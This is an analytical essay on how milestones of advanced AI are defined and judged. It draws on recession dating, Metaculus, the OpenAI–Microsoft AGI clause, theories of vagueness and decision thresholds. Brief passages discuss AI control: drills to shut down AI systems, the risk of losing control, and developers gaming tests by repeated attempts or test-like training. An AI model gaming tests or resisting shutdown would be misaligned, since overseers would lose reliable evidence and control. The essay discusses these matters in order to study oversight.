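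Until such knowledge exists, people can check conditions that make mistakes easier to correct. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. Governments could also hold regular drills to test whether they can shut down the AI systems that run essential services and keep those services going by other means. These checks describe the present, like Linz and Stepan's evidence that no important group is plotting a coup. They can support a forecast for a stated period, such as a 1% risk of losing control in the next ten years, but they don't prove that the future is safe.

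### Whose values set the criterion

Smallpox eradication was also unusually easy to judge because almost nobody wanted the disease to continue. All 155 WHO member states accepted the result. Daniel and Stepan, by contrast, disagreed about Tunisia because they wanted different things from democracy.

Disagreements about AI are likely to grow as the criterion for success becomes more demanding. Nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, but people have different ideas of a good future. For some, it would include handing most decisions to wise AI systems. Others would consider that a disaster even if everyone had agreed to it. Carlsmith does not count a voluntary transfer of power as a loss of control, so his definition leaves open whether such a transfer would be good.

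Carlsmith's definition of a solution also leaves open who benefits. A totalitarian government with safe access to superintelligent AI could meet it while using the AI mainly to oppress its people, who would have little reason to call the transition a success. Carlsmith recognises that his definition allows this, because his Benefits criterion requires only that some people could use the AI for good.

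Carlsmith thinks AI systems might well be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake. If they are, many methods of controlling them would raise serious ethical problems. Someone who gave weight to those interests could look at a safe and prosperous society and judge that its success depended on mistreating billions of minds.

Calling a transition a "success" can hide the speaker's values. O'Donnell had a similar suspicion about calling a democracy "consolidated", which he thought might mean only that its institutions worked in ways the speaker expected and approved of. It is clearer to name a minimum that nearly everyone accepts, such as no extinction and no permanent tyranny, and to report other results separately. An observer might then find that incomes had doubled, that most people had lost their political influence, and that nobody knew whether the AI systems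 could suffer. People could agree on these findings and still disagree about whether the transition had gone well.

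## Who decides whether the criteria are met

The end of smallpox became official when WHO's member states accepted the findings of a commission of experts. Any other criterion also needs an adjudicator, meaning the person, committee or rule that decides whether events have met it. The choice of adjudicator affects which evidence counts, how long a decision takes and whether whoever decides also profits from the verdict.

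### A committee that dates recessions

In the United States, a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when recessions begin and end. The committee looks for a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, a decline must have some depth, spread and duration, but an extreme result on one can partly make up for a weak result on another. The committee relies mainly on six monthly series, including employment, income and industrial production, and gives them no fixed weights.

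The committee used this freedom in 2020. Economic activity peaked in February and then collapsed, and in June the committee announced a recession, reasoning that the drop was deep and widespread enough to count even if it proved brief. The decline lasted two months, although the committee's definition calls for "more than a few".

That announcement, the committee's fastest, came four months after the peak. The announcement of the December 2007 peak took 12 months. Since 1980 the committee has taken an average of about seven months to announce the start of a recession and 15 to announce the end. It announced the peaks of July 1990 and February 2020 after those recessions were already over. The committee waits until it has no doubt and the statisticians have made their usual revisions, and it has not changed a date since its creation in 1978.

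Journalists often use a simpler rule, under which a recession is two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. It should be faster, because nobody has to deliberate. Statisticians publish their first estimate about a month after a quarter ends, so the earliest anyone could identify a recession with this rule is seven months after the decline begins. After the peak of December 2007, the earliest date would have been the end of July 2008, four months before the committee's announcement.

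GDP rose in the second quarter of 2008, and the first two consecutive declines came in the third and fourth quarters. The estimate for the fourth quarter appeared at the end of January 2009, two months after the committee had announced the recession. In 2020 the committee made its announcement before the second quarter had ended. On current figures, GDP in 2001 does not meet the rule of two consecutive quarterly declines, although the committee identified a recession that year.

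The rule's main advantage is that anyone can apply it and nobody can call it biased. But it doesn't specify which version of the figures to use. The first estimates for 2022 showed two consecutive declines, but statisticians later revised the second into a small rise.

The NBER's president appoints the committee's members, who are experts on the economy as a whole. They gain nothing by choosing one date over another, but waiting helps them keep a reputation for never having to correct a date. The delay is less of a problem for historians than for a finance minister who has to decide on emergency spending.

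A new committee on AI could copy NBER's procedure but not its authority. NBER published its first business cycle dates in 1929, and the US government did not begin printing them until 1961, without endorsing them. Even a long-established committee can face strong opposition to its decision, as the geologists' vote on the Anthropocene showed.

### Questions a clairvoyant could answer

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, proposed a test for whether a question is clear enough to forecast. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future, but won't make judgements for anyone, could answer it without asking what it means.

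"Will there be a recession in 2027?" fails the test because it leaves open how deep a decline has to be. "Will the first official estimates show GDP falling in two consecutive quarters of 2027?" passes. So does "Will NBER's committee announce a peak that falls in 2027?", even though the committee's own definition fails. A forecaster can make a vague question precise by deferring to an adjudicator, but then has to predict the adjudicator's behaviour as well as the economy. The Polymarket traders who bet on whether OpenAI would announce AGI had the same problem, and their adjudicator, OpenAI, had an interest in the answer.

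Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, tries to define a modest form of AGI through four tests. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) asks for the date when someone publicly announces a single system that can pass all four. One is a Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Another uses Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, the reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy.

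| Requirement | What the clairvoyant might have to ask |
|---|---|
| One unified software system | Does a single network count if its developers trained it specially for each task on the list? |
| Reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | How often is "reliably"? Who are the judges, and how long do they have? |
| Scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande | Which version, if the system passes one and fails another? |
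| Reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015–2020, using images of the pages | Which year's exam? |
| Learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play | Do written guides to the game in the training data count as play? |

The SAT requirement nearly passes Howard's test. The requirement for one unified system is much looser than it looks, because a developer could train an existing language model further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the game. It would still be one network, but it might be no better than before at anything else.

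A question can also pass Howard's test and still be impossible to settle in practice. The clairvoyant knows how many hours a system spent playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, but everyone else needs the developer's training records. A useful criterion has to depend on facts that somebody can obtain and is willing to share.

The Loebner requirement causes the most trouble. The Loebner Prize was a yearly Turing test contest last held in 2019, the year before Metaculus opened the question. The question only requires passing a test "of the type" that would win the silver prize, so a system could still meet it. But no organiser is left to set the rules, so Metaculus's administrators had to work out the standard from transcripts of past contests, in which judges asked Winograd schema questions. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four tests because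 it is the only adversarial one. A judge who notices a weakness can keep pressing on it, whereas an exam's questions don't change in response to a system's answers.

In August 2025 the median forecast of 1,674 people was 19 April 2027. On 26 July 2026 the question was still open on Metaculus's list of AGI questions, with a median of 23 August 2028. The expected wait had grown from about 20 months to 25, even though AI had improved quickly during the year. Forecasters may have concluded that the testing would cause the delay, rather than the AI, because no one is obliged to organise an old-fashioned Turing test or publish a result for a 1980s video game. Other explanations are possible, including a change in who was forecasting.

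The question's title has also changed. An earlier version was *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, so someone who quoted Metaculus' forecast for "AGI" in 2020 may have been quoting the question that now concerns only "weakly general" AI.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received rights only to technology developed before AGI. Their contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it used the definition of AGI from OpenAI's charter. That definition doesn't specify which people a system has to outperform or at how much of their work, so it mattered a great deal who would apply it.

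In November 2023 VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's board would decide whether a system was AGI. Three of them, including Altman, also worked for the company. Microsoft's licence would not cover any system that the board decided was AGI. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought this was an unusual decision to leave to a board but saw no legal obstacle. He warned that it could lead to a "big dispute" with Microsoft. By the end of that month the board had dismissed Altman, he had returned as chief executive, and only one of the six was still a director. The parties to a contract can leave a decision to a board without knowing who will be on it when the decision has to be made.

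OpenAI stood to gain from announcing AGI, at Microsoft's expense. Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's sole right to decide whether AGI had been reached as possible leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly feared a premature declaration.

A later agreement reportedly addressed that fear by adding a financial test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Willison (2026), traces the wording through public statements and press reports. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder wrote that this could take many years, since OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

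The profit test protected Microsoft well, because OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights simply by declaring that a new model was clever enough. But profit is weak evidence of whether a system is AGI. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular but limited product, or build AGI and give it away. The test was also less objective than it sounds, because the reported wording concerned the *ability* to generate profits, which somebody would still have had to forecast.

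In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI would still make the declaration, but that an independent expert panel would then have to verify it (Microsoft, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's duty to share revenue with Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless they had already expired in 2030. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 either way.

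Large payments still depended on when AGI was verified. If, for illustration, OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft a fifth of it, verifying AGI one year earlier would have saved OpenAI $10 billion. The panel reduced the danger of a false declaration, but on the announced terms it had nothing to verify until OpenAI chose to declare AGI. The announcement also left out who would sit on the panel and what test they would use.

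The panel announced no verdict before the terms changed again. In February 2026 the companies confirmed that the contractual definition and the process had not changed. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

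Willison infers that the AGI clause no longer applies. OpenAI's announcement never mentions AGI, but his inference is reasonable because none of the announced terms depends on reaching it. The companies had struggled to define that condition, and they replaced it with a date and a sum of money, which an accountant can check. This removed the ambiguity but also the clause's original purpose, which was to leave AGI to the nonprofit "and the rest of humanity", as OpenAI had asked Microsoft to do in 2019.

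### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI has also judged a milestone without an outside party. In October 2025, Altman said the company could plausibly have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days.

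The clairvoyant would have to ask how often the system must succeed and how much direction people may give it. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition allows human direction, and it isn't clear that any amount of intervention would have contradicted it. These tasks also take a working day at most, whereas the definition extends to tasks that take several days, and OpenAI acknowledges that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

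The success rates are uncertain too. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and excluded the cases where the outcome was unclear. Suppose that out of 100 tasks an agent clearly completed 50, clearly failed 20 and left 30 in doubt. Leaving out the doubtful cases gives a success rate of 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. (These figures are invented.)

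Other figures measure how much OpenAI uses its agents. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day. These figures show that researchers find the agents worth running, but both would also rise if the agents wasted more time.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI "set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements, and published the grade". The objection is fair, but it applies more to the conclusion than to the data, which nobody outside the company could have produced. OpenAI also published the intervention rate, which weakens its claim. It calls its measurements preliminary and wants the law to require companies to track their progress publicly. Anthropic also assessed itself when it determined in November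 that it had met its threshold for doubled AI progress, but METR had examined the company's records first.

A company that assesses itself may be biased in either direction. It may want to claim that it has reached a milestone that impresses investors, and to deny that it has crossed a threshold that would require it to buy expensive safeguards. To judge a self-assessment, a reader needs to know what the company stood to gain or lose from each answer.

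| Adjudicator | Rule | Evidence | Delay | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBER's committee | Judgement about depth, spread and duration | Published economic statistics | 4 to 21 months | Members gain from being right, even if late |
| Metaculus | Four listed tests, which administrators interpret | A publicly announced system and its results | Open since January 2020 | Nobody has much reason to pay for the tests |
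| The AGI panel of October 2025 | The contract's definition of AGI | Not announced | No verdict announced before the terms changed | OpenAI gains from a yes, Microsoft from a no |
| OpenAI on its research intern | OpenAI's own definition | Internal records | Verdict within the target month | OpenAI gains from a yes |

### What can go wrong, and what it costs to prevent

A criterion that has to last for decades will probably outlast the tests it names. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Other tests disappear because their organisers lose interest or money. The remedy is to name a replacement test in advance. For example, Metaculus could have specified that if nobody held the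 Loebner contest for two years, a named university would run a test of a set length, using judges with a set level of experience.

This would bring back some of the discretion that a written rule is supposed to remove, because the university would have to decide what counts as an equally hard test. Results from the new test would also not be strictly comparable with the old ones, which matters if the criterion measures change from a baseline. Developing new tests costs money, and Sarma and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to fund organisations that keep doing it.

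An independent adjudicator can address the conflict of interest when one party gains from the verdict, but will see only what the company is willing to show. Readers may see even less, as they did with METR's redacted report on Anthropic. People who know enough to judge frontier AI have often worked for the companies that build it, or hope to work for them. An independent judgment therefore takes longer and rests on less evidence, and a small independent panel may also have less expertise.

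The parties can also make less depend on the verdict. OpenAI and Microsoft did this when they fixed their payments by date and capped the total, and many commercial contracts could do the same. However, the agreement then no longer responds to the event it was written for. This makes the approach unsuitable for safety rules. If a model becomes dangerous in 2027, a safeguard scheduled for 2030 comes too late, and one that starts in 2026 regardless of what the model can do may be expensive and unnecessary.

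Thresholds also change the behaviour of the people they apply to. A developer who wants to pass can train a system on material resembling the test, or repeat the test until the system passes by chance. If a system has a 5% chance of passing on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Someone who saw only a public demonstration of the successful attempt couldn't tell this system from one that passes every time.

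Testers can prevent this by keeping the questions secret, counting every attempt and using several indicators. But secret questions stop outsiders from checking whether the test is fair, and several indicators can easily lead to different verdicts. Aiming at a threshold does no harm when the threshold is the result people want. Health workers were supposed to aim for two years without a case of smallpox. They could also have reached that target by not looking for cases, so the search for cases and the reward for reporting one were very important.

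Changing a criterion after the fact is harder to detect if nobody wrote it down beforehand. In the remark that TechRadar quotes, Altman did not define an "intern-level" assistant. Particle.news' *OpenAI Unveils Roadmap to Build a Fully Automated AI Researcher*, a news digest, later described the goal as an "autonomous" intern, while the September announcement describes the intern as working "under human direction". Working under direction might be a lower standard than autonomy, but "autonomous" might also be the digest's loose paraphrase, and human interns work under direction too. The change in the AGI clause is much better documented. OpenAI and Microsoft both agreed to each version, but an outsider waiting for OpenAI to "reach AGI" under the contract was waiting for a different event in 2019, 2023 and 2025.

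The remedy is to publish the exact wording of the criteria, with a date, before the results are known. The drawback is that any mistakes in the wording become binding. If NBER's committee had followed its traditional definition strictly, it might have had to leave the collapse of 2020 off its list of recessions. Instead it announced its reasoning for counting it as one in June, before it had determined how long the decline lasted, so it could not have been fitting the rule to a known duration.

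An adjudicator sometimes has to amend a criterion after some results are in. It can then report the verdict under both versions. Metaculus, for example, could announce that a system had passed the three tests that still exist and that nobody had run the fourth. Forecasters who lost points under one version would still complain, but readers could tell whether a verdict changed because of the AI or because of the new wording.

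## Reaching a verdict when precise definitions disagree

An adjudicator may accurately report that the transition has begun under one version of a criterion but not under another, but people who want to know whether it has begun still have to decide what to conclude. Philosophers have worked on a simple form of this problem since ancient Greece.

### The transition that never begins

The industrial revolution had not begun on 1 January 1700. One more day of ordinary building and inventing could hardly have made the difference, so it had not begun on 2 January either. Repeating this step about 73,000 times leads to the conclusion that it had not begun by 1900. The argument also works backwards. The industrial revolution had clearly begun by 1900, and if it had begun by a given day, it had surely begun by the day before. Repeating that step leads to the conclusion that it had begun by 1700,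 and even by the time of ancient Egypt.

This is a sorites argument, named after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits the original to Eubulides, who asked in the fourth century BC how many grains of wheat make a heap. The argument applies to any vague word whose cases form a series of tiny steps, such as the days of a gradual transition.

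Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion, so most philosophers look for the fault in the premise that one more day never makes the difference.

#### A boundary nobody can find

Timothy Williamson holds that one day did make the difference. On his account, the way people use a vague word gives it a sharp boundary, but they can't find out where the boundary lies. Suppose the industrial revolution began on 5 May 1771. A historian who believes it had begun by 6 May is right, but she would have believed the same about 4 May and been wrong, so she is right by luck and doesn't know that it had begun.

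This theory preserves ordinary logic, in which every statement is either true or false. But it implies a boundary that nobody can explain. Nobody can survey everything that people say and would say, and nobody knows the rule by which this usage determines a date. Collins (2018), in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*, also cites Timothy Endicott's objection that a community of speakers has no sharp boundary. Engineers, investors and newspaper readers use "AGI" differently, and nothing determines whose usage counts.

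If Williamson is right, people could later be certain that the singularity had happened, but they could not work out the day, even from a complete record of events. Hindsight would then help less than Anil Seth suggested when he said that people would recognise the singularity only afterwards.

#### True on every acceptable definition

Kit Fine and other supervaluationists deny that there is a hidden boundary, because people never made the word's meaning that exact. A vague word has many acceptable precisifications, or ways of making its meaning exact. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose the acceptable starting dates for the industrial revolution run from 1760 to 1830. Then "it had begun by 1850" is true, "it had begun by 1700" is false, and "it had begun by 1780" is neither. The sorites argument fails because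 every precisification has a day that makes the difference, though the day varies between precisifications.

Supervaluationists have to accept that the industrial revolution had a first day, while denying that it is true of any particular day that it was the first. Rosanna Keefe admits that this is counterintuitive, but defends supervaluationism because she thinks it does better overall than its rivals.

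A more practical difficulty is that "acceptable" is also vague. Collins gives the example of a man five feet tall. He is definitely short only if every acceptable definition of "short" includes him, and it isn't clear whether a cut-off at 4 feet 11 inches is acceptable. For the industrial revolution, few people would accept a start in 1600, but 1740 is harder to rule out.

#### True to a degree

On a third view, a statement can be partly true. Suppose that "the industrial revolution has not begun" was completely true at the start of 1760, completely false at the start of 1830, and lost the same amount of truth every day in between. On a common version of the theory, each premise that one more day makes no difference is then about 0.99996 true. The small daily losses add up over about 25,600 days until the statement is completely false.

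Degrees of truth fit the experience of gradual change well, but someone has to choose the numbers, and it is hard to see why "industrialisation has begun" should be 0.5 true in 1795 rather than 0.6. When a change has several dimensions, it may not even be possible to rank cases. If one country has many factories and few large towns, and another has few factories and many large towns, neither has clearly industrialised more. Many versions of the approach also make "it has begun and it has not begun" half true at the midpoint, although it looks like a contradiction. Dorothy Edgington's version avoids this by keeping classical logic.

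### Replacing the vague word

People who need an answer can also replace the vague word with an exact one, which Rudolf Carnap called explication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, he wanted the new concept to be more exact than the old one, similar enough to do its job, and fruitful, meaning useful for stating laws or for connecting a subject with established theories. He considered simplicity last, to choose between concepts that meet the other criteria equally well.

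Carnap allowed a precise concept to differ a good deal from the everyday one it replaced. Whales were fish in the everyday sense, but biologists defined fish to exclude them because that category was more useful for research. Carnap also thought one word could have several good replacements. Suppose a clue raises the probability of a suspect's guilt from 10% to 30%. One detective says the clue confirms the suspect's guilt, and another denies it. They can both be right if the first uses "confirms" to mean "makes more likely than before" and the second uses it to mean "makes likely".

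Carnap's criteria show the weaknesses of definitions of advanced AI, but they don't determine which definition is best. Annual growth of 30% in world output is exact and simple, and economists can connect it with existing theories of growth. But it isn't very similar to what most people mean by advanced AI, since a company could automate all its research before world output changed. A 100% score on the ten-domain test is closer to the ordinary idea of intelligence, but less simple. Carnap gave no weights for the criteria, and he held that no precise definition is the correct replacement for a vague concept.

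P. F. Strawson objected that explication "change[s] the subject" instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from loose language and disappear once stated exactly. His reply is convincing for some questions about transitions. Once historians know how output, wages and the use of machines changed each year, there may be nothing left to discover about whether the industrial revolution "really" began in 1760 or 1780.

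Replacing a vague question with a precise one is less convincing when the vague question concerns something people care about. Learning that a capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before does not tell someone whether AI has escaped human control. The risk of misunderstanding is greatest when a result meets an exact definition but the speaker announces it using the old word, because the audience will assume the old meaning. Reporting "a score of 100% on this test" is less exciting than announcing "AGI", but it avoids the misunderstanding.

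### The argument that AGI has already arrived

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by four researchers at the University of California San Diego: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and the data scientist David Danks. They argued that, by reasonable standards, current large language models are already AGI. According to the university's account of the comment, they understand general intelligence as breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within them.

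Chen and his colleagues first reject requirements that they consider mistaken. They argue that general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect or universal, since no person can do everything. It doesn't have to work like a human brain or surpass one. It doesn't need a body either, and they cite Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They accept that language models make things up, but point out that people also have false memories and biases.

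They then look at three levels of evidence.

| Level | Evidence required | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Met |
| Expert | Gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Met |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not required, since few people achieve them |

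Chen and his colleagues' best argument is that if people credit one another with general intelligence based on conversation, exams and work, it seems arbitrary to ignore the same evidence from a machine. But the argument depends on which human abilities are inessential. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for storing new long-term memories. Chen and his colleagues could reply that a person with severe amnesia is still intelligent. That seems right, but such a person could not hold most jobs without help, so someone interested in the economic effects of AI has good reason to keep memory as a requirement.

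#### Inside the cloud

Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud that hikers walk into. He would set the bar "a bit higher" than the *Nature* piece does, but in his Forethought essay he agrees that it is already debatable whether people are inside the cloud.

A little arithmetic supports his view that the concept is useful from a distance and much less so near its boundary. Suppose that the acceptable definitions of AGI will all be met at some point between 2026 and 2040. In 1990 the vagueness made a difference of seven years either way to an event about 43 years off, which hardly mattered to anyone's plans. In 2026 the same vagueness leaves people unsure whether the event is happening now or is 14 years away. (The dates are invented.)

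#### A framework for judging such claims

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposed a procedure in June for examining definitions of AGI before anyone uses them to reach a public verdict. It rates each definition as low, partial or high on five questions:

- Can competent people turn it into a test and agree on the result?
- Does it require breadth, across domains that its proponents fixed in advance?
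- Does it make clear whether a system must act autonomously?
- Does it specify the standard of comparison, such as which people the system has to match?
- Will results still be comparable after someone revises the test?

Aguilera Briones does not add up the ratings, because a total would hide the disagreements. A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone outside can check it, and who may change the rules.

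Aguilera Briones tried the procedure on an invented claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. A definition based on performance could support the claim if people accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. Morris and colleagues, however, had rated systems only as "emerging" on their scale. Hendrycks and colleagues' test did not support the claim, and OpenAI's definition, based on economically valuable work, left it undecided. Aguilera Briones found that the claim uses the demanding label "well-educated adult" but leaves out the full range of abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test under it.

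The definitions that made it easiest to declare AGI also got the lowest ratings. A low rating means only that a definition is a poor basis for public verdicts, not that it is false. One person gave the ratings, and he acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would give the same ones. His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025. It includes a best score of 24% on a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, and newer systems have since scored higher.

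The *Nature* argument is stronger than Johnson's invented claim because it gives levels of evidence and explicitly excludes autonomy from intelligence. But by his account, it has no fixed list of domains and no pass mark for each, so two careful judges could still disagree about a particular system.

### Eight verdicts for late 2026

The claim that advanced AI had arrived by the end of November 2026 can show how much the choice of definition matters. Two more definitions are useful here. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties and compares AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. It sets no pass mark for AGI, so the table uses one of the profiles it describes, in which a system beats the median person on all ten faculties. For *AI Researchers'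 Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about a process in which AI builds ever better AI, until the process sustains itself without human intervention.

| Definition | Latest reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and his colleagues: breadth and depth comparable to an individual person's | Language models meet the first two levels of evidence (February 2026) | Met |
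| Hendrycks and colleagues: a score of 100% | 57%, for GPT-5 in 2025 | Undecided |
| Burnell and colleagues: above the human median on all ten faculties | Profiles of hypothetical systems only (March 2026) | Undecided |
| Karnofsky: AI can do the tasks that earned more than half of all wages in 2016 | No list of the world's tasks and their wages | Undecided |
| Anthropic's policy: doubled AI progress | About 1.9 times at Anthropic, according to METR (November 2026) | Undecided |
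| Field and colleagues: AI improves itself without human intervention | AI could not yet build its successors without people, according to Amodei (November 2026) | Not met |
| Explosive growth: world output rises by 30% a year | About 3% | Not met |
| Cotra: an AI population that could sustain itself | People still run the mines, factories and power grids | Not met |

Several of these verdicts depend on rules that someone had to choose. GPT-5's score is more than a year old, and marking the definition "not met" would assume that the score also holds for newer systems. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the score rose by about one percentage point a month. At that pace, a system from late 2026 would score a little over 70%, and at twice that pace, a little under 90%. These extrapolations make a pass unlikely, but they can't replace a test of a newer system.

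Burnell and colleagues' definition is undecided because they consider existing tests insufficient, with large gaps in their coverage of attention, learning, social understanding and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Anthropic's threshold is undecided because METR's estimate is so close to two. An adjudicator who deferred to Anthropic's own determination would mark the threshold "met".

#### What each theory makes of the table

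On Williamson's theory, the claim that advanced AI has arrived is already true or false, but the table can't show which, so a bet on it could never pay out. The answer also depends on how people use the words, and usage changes. If most people came to speak as Chen and his colleagues do, the sentence "AGI exists" could become true even if AI had not improved.

A supervaluationist who accepts all eight definitions would conclude that the claim is neither true nor false, because at least one definition is met and three are not. New measurements to test whether the four undecided definitions are met could not change this verdict.

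On a degree theory, one could use the share of definitions that are met as the degree of truth. That share is between 1/8 and 5/8, depending on how the undecided definitions turn out. Counting each undecided definition as half true would be a mistake, since a definition can be fully met without anyone having measured it. Using the share also treats all eight definitions as equally good, which is only one of many ways to assign a degree.

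These results react very differently to a change in the list.

| Change to the list | If a claim must hold on every definition | Share of definitions met |
|---|---|---|
| None | Neither true nor false | 13% to 63% |
| Remove Chen and his colleagues' | Can't be true; false if all four undecided ones are unmet | 0% to 57% |
| Remove the three that are unmet | Can't be false; true if all four undecided ones are met | 20% to 100% |
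| Add one that current AI meets | Neither true nor false | 22% to 67% |
| Add one that nothing can ever meet | Neither true nor false | 11% to 56% |

The last row is a real possibility. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics can't adequately model the systems that people would have to model to build it. If AGI in the essay's sense is impossible, a supervaluationist who accepts that definition can never call a claim that AGI has arrived true, whatever AI does. A supervaluationist who accepts a definition that a pocket calculator meets can never call such a claim false. A single extreme definition is enough to block a verdict, so most of the argument will be about which definitions are acceptable.

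A verdict based on the share of definitions met is harder to block but easier to manipulate. Someone can raise the share by adding slightly different versions of a definition that AI already meets. Giving each family of definitions equal weight would reduce this problem, but people would then argue about how to group the definitions into families.

One reason not to combine the eight definitions at all is that supervaluationism was designed for vague words such as "short", whose precisifications draw different lines on one scale. The eight definitions measure capability, economic effect, the speed of research and independence from people, so much of their disagreement comes from ambiguity rather than vagueness. Separate verdicts are also more informative than a combined one. By late 2026, one definition of human-like capability had arguably been met, AI research at one leading company was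 close to twice as fast as before, and neither explosive growth nor self-sufficient AI had arrived.

### Choosing a definition by the decision it serves

Separate verdicts are still awkward for someone who has to act. One proposal is to start from the decision and use the definition that serves it best. Ord does this when he sets his threshold at civilisational change, because people will want most of their plans to produce results before then. Aguilera Briones similarly distinguishes several purposes. For example, a definition for triggering safety measures should apply early and tolerate false alarms, while one for settling contracts should not. Delia Graff Fara's theory of vagueness includes the related idea that a vague word has a sharp boundary, which moves with the speaker's interests.

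A decision affects how much certainty is needed as well as what to measure. Let F be the cost of acting when the condition doesn't hold, M the cost of failing to act when it does, and p the probability that it holds. Acting is better when the expected cost of not acting is higher:

p · M > (1 − p) · F, so p > F/(F + M)

#### Securing AI laboratories

Suppose that a regulator has to decide when AI companies must record all their automated research and protect it against theft and sabotage. The danger is that AI speeds up its own development before anyone can check it, so the relevant definition is about the pace of research. If missing the change would cost 20 times as much as a false alarm, the regulator should act once the probability exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. (This ratio, like the next one, is invented.)

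METR's interval implies a chance of very roughly 40% that progress at Anthropic had at least doubled. The regulator should therefore act, even though the table's verdict is "undecided". Growth of 30% a year would probably come too late for this regulator to use as its condition.

#### Replacing taxes on wages

A finance ministry has to decide when to rebuild a tax system that depends on wages, in case AI takes over most paid work. Such a reform is expensive and hard to undo. If a false alarm would cost four times as much as a delay, the ministry should wait until the probability of such a takeover exceeds 80%. Doubled progress at Anthropic is the wrong condition for this decision because it measures how fast one company's models improve, not whether people have lost jobs.

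None of the eight definitions serves the ministry well. Karnofsky's comes closest, but it measures what AI could do, and tax revenue depends on what employers pay people to do. The ministry would do better with a new criterion, such as wages falling below a stated share of national income for three years in a row, together with evidence that AI was the main cause.

That criterion would be a poor explication of "advanced AI", because it has little similarity to the ordinary idea. Brun (2016) reserves the term "explication" for redesigning concepts to advance a theory, and distinguishes this from adding exactness for practical reasons. The ministry only needs exactness for practical reasons and never claimed to answer whether AGI had arrived, so Strawson's objection doesn't apply to it.

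The regulator can act in 2026 while the ministry waits, and neither has to call the other wrong.

#### Where the proposal fails

The proposal works less well when people disagree about the decision itself. A company that opposes new safety rules may say the decision is about jobs and point out that few people have lost their jobs. Two regulators with the same goal may also disagree about whether a missed warning would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm or only twice as bad. If it is only twice as bad, the required probability rises from 5% to 33%. METR's rough estimate of 40% still exceeds 33%, but the margin is much smaller than the estimate's uncertainty.

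Some decisions need only a crude threshold. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were split on whether governments should set "red lines", limits that trigger a strong response when AI crosses them. But almost all favoured measures to make AI development more transparent. A duty to report is less burdensome than a duty to stop, so it can begin at a low threshold, and the reports would supply measurements for later decisions that need a more exact threshold.

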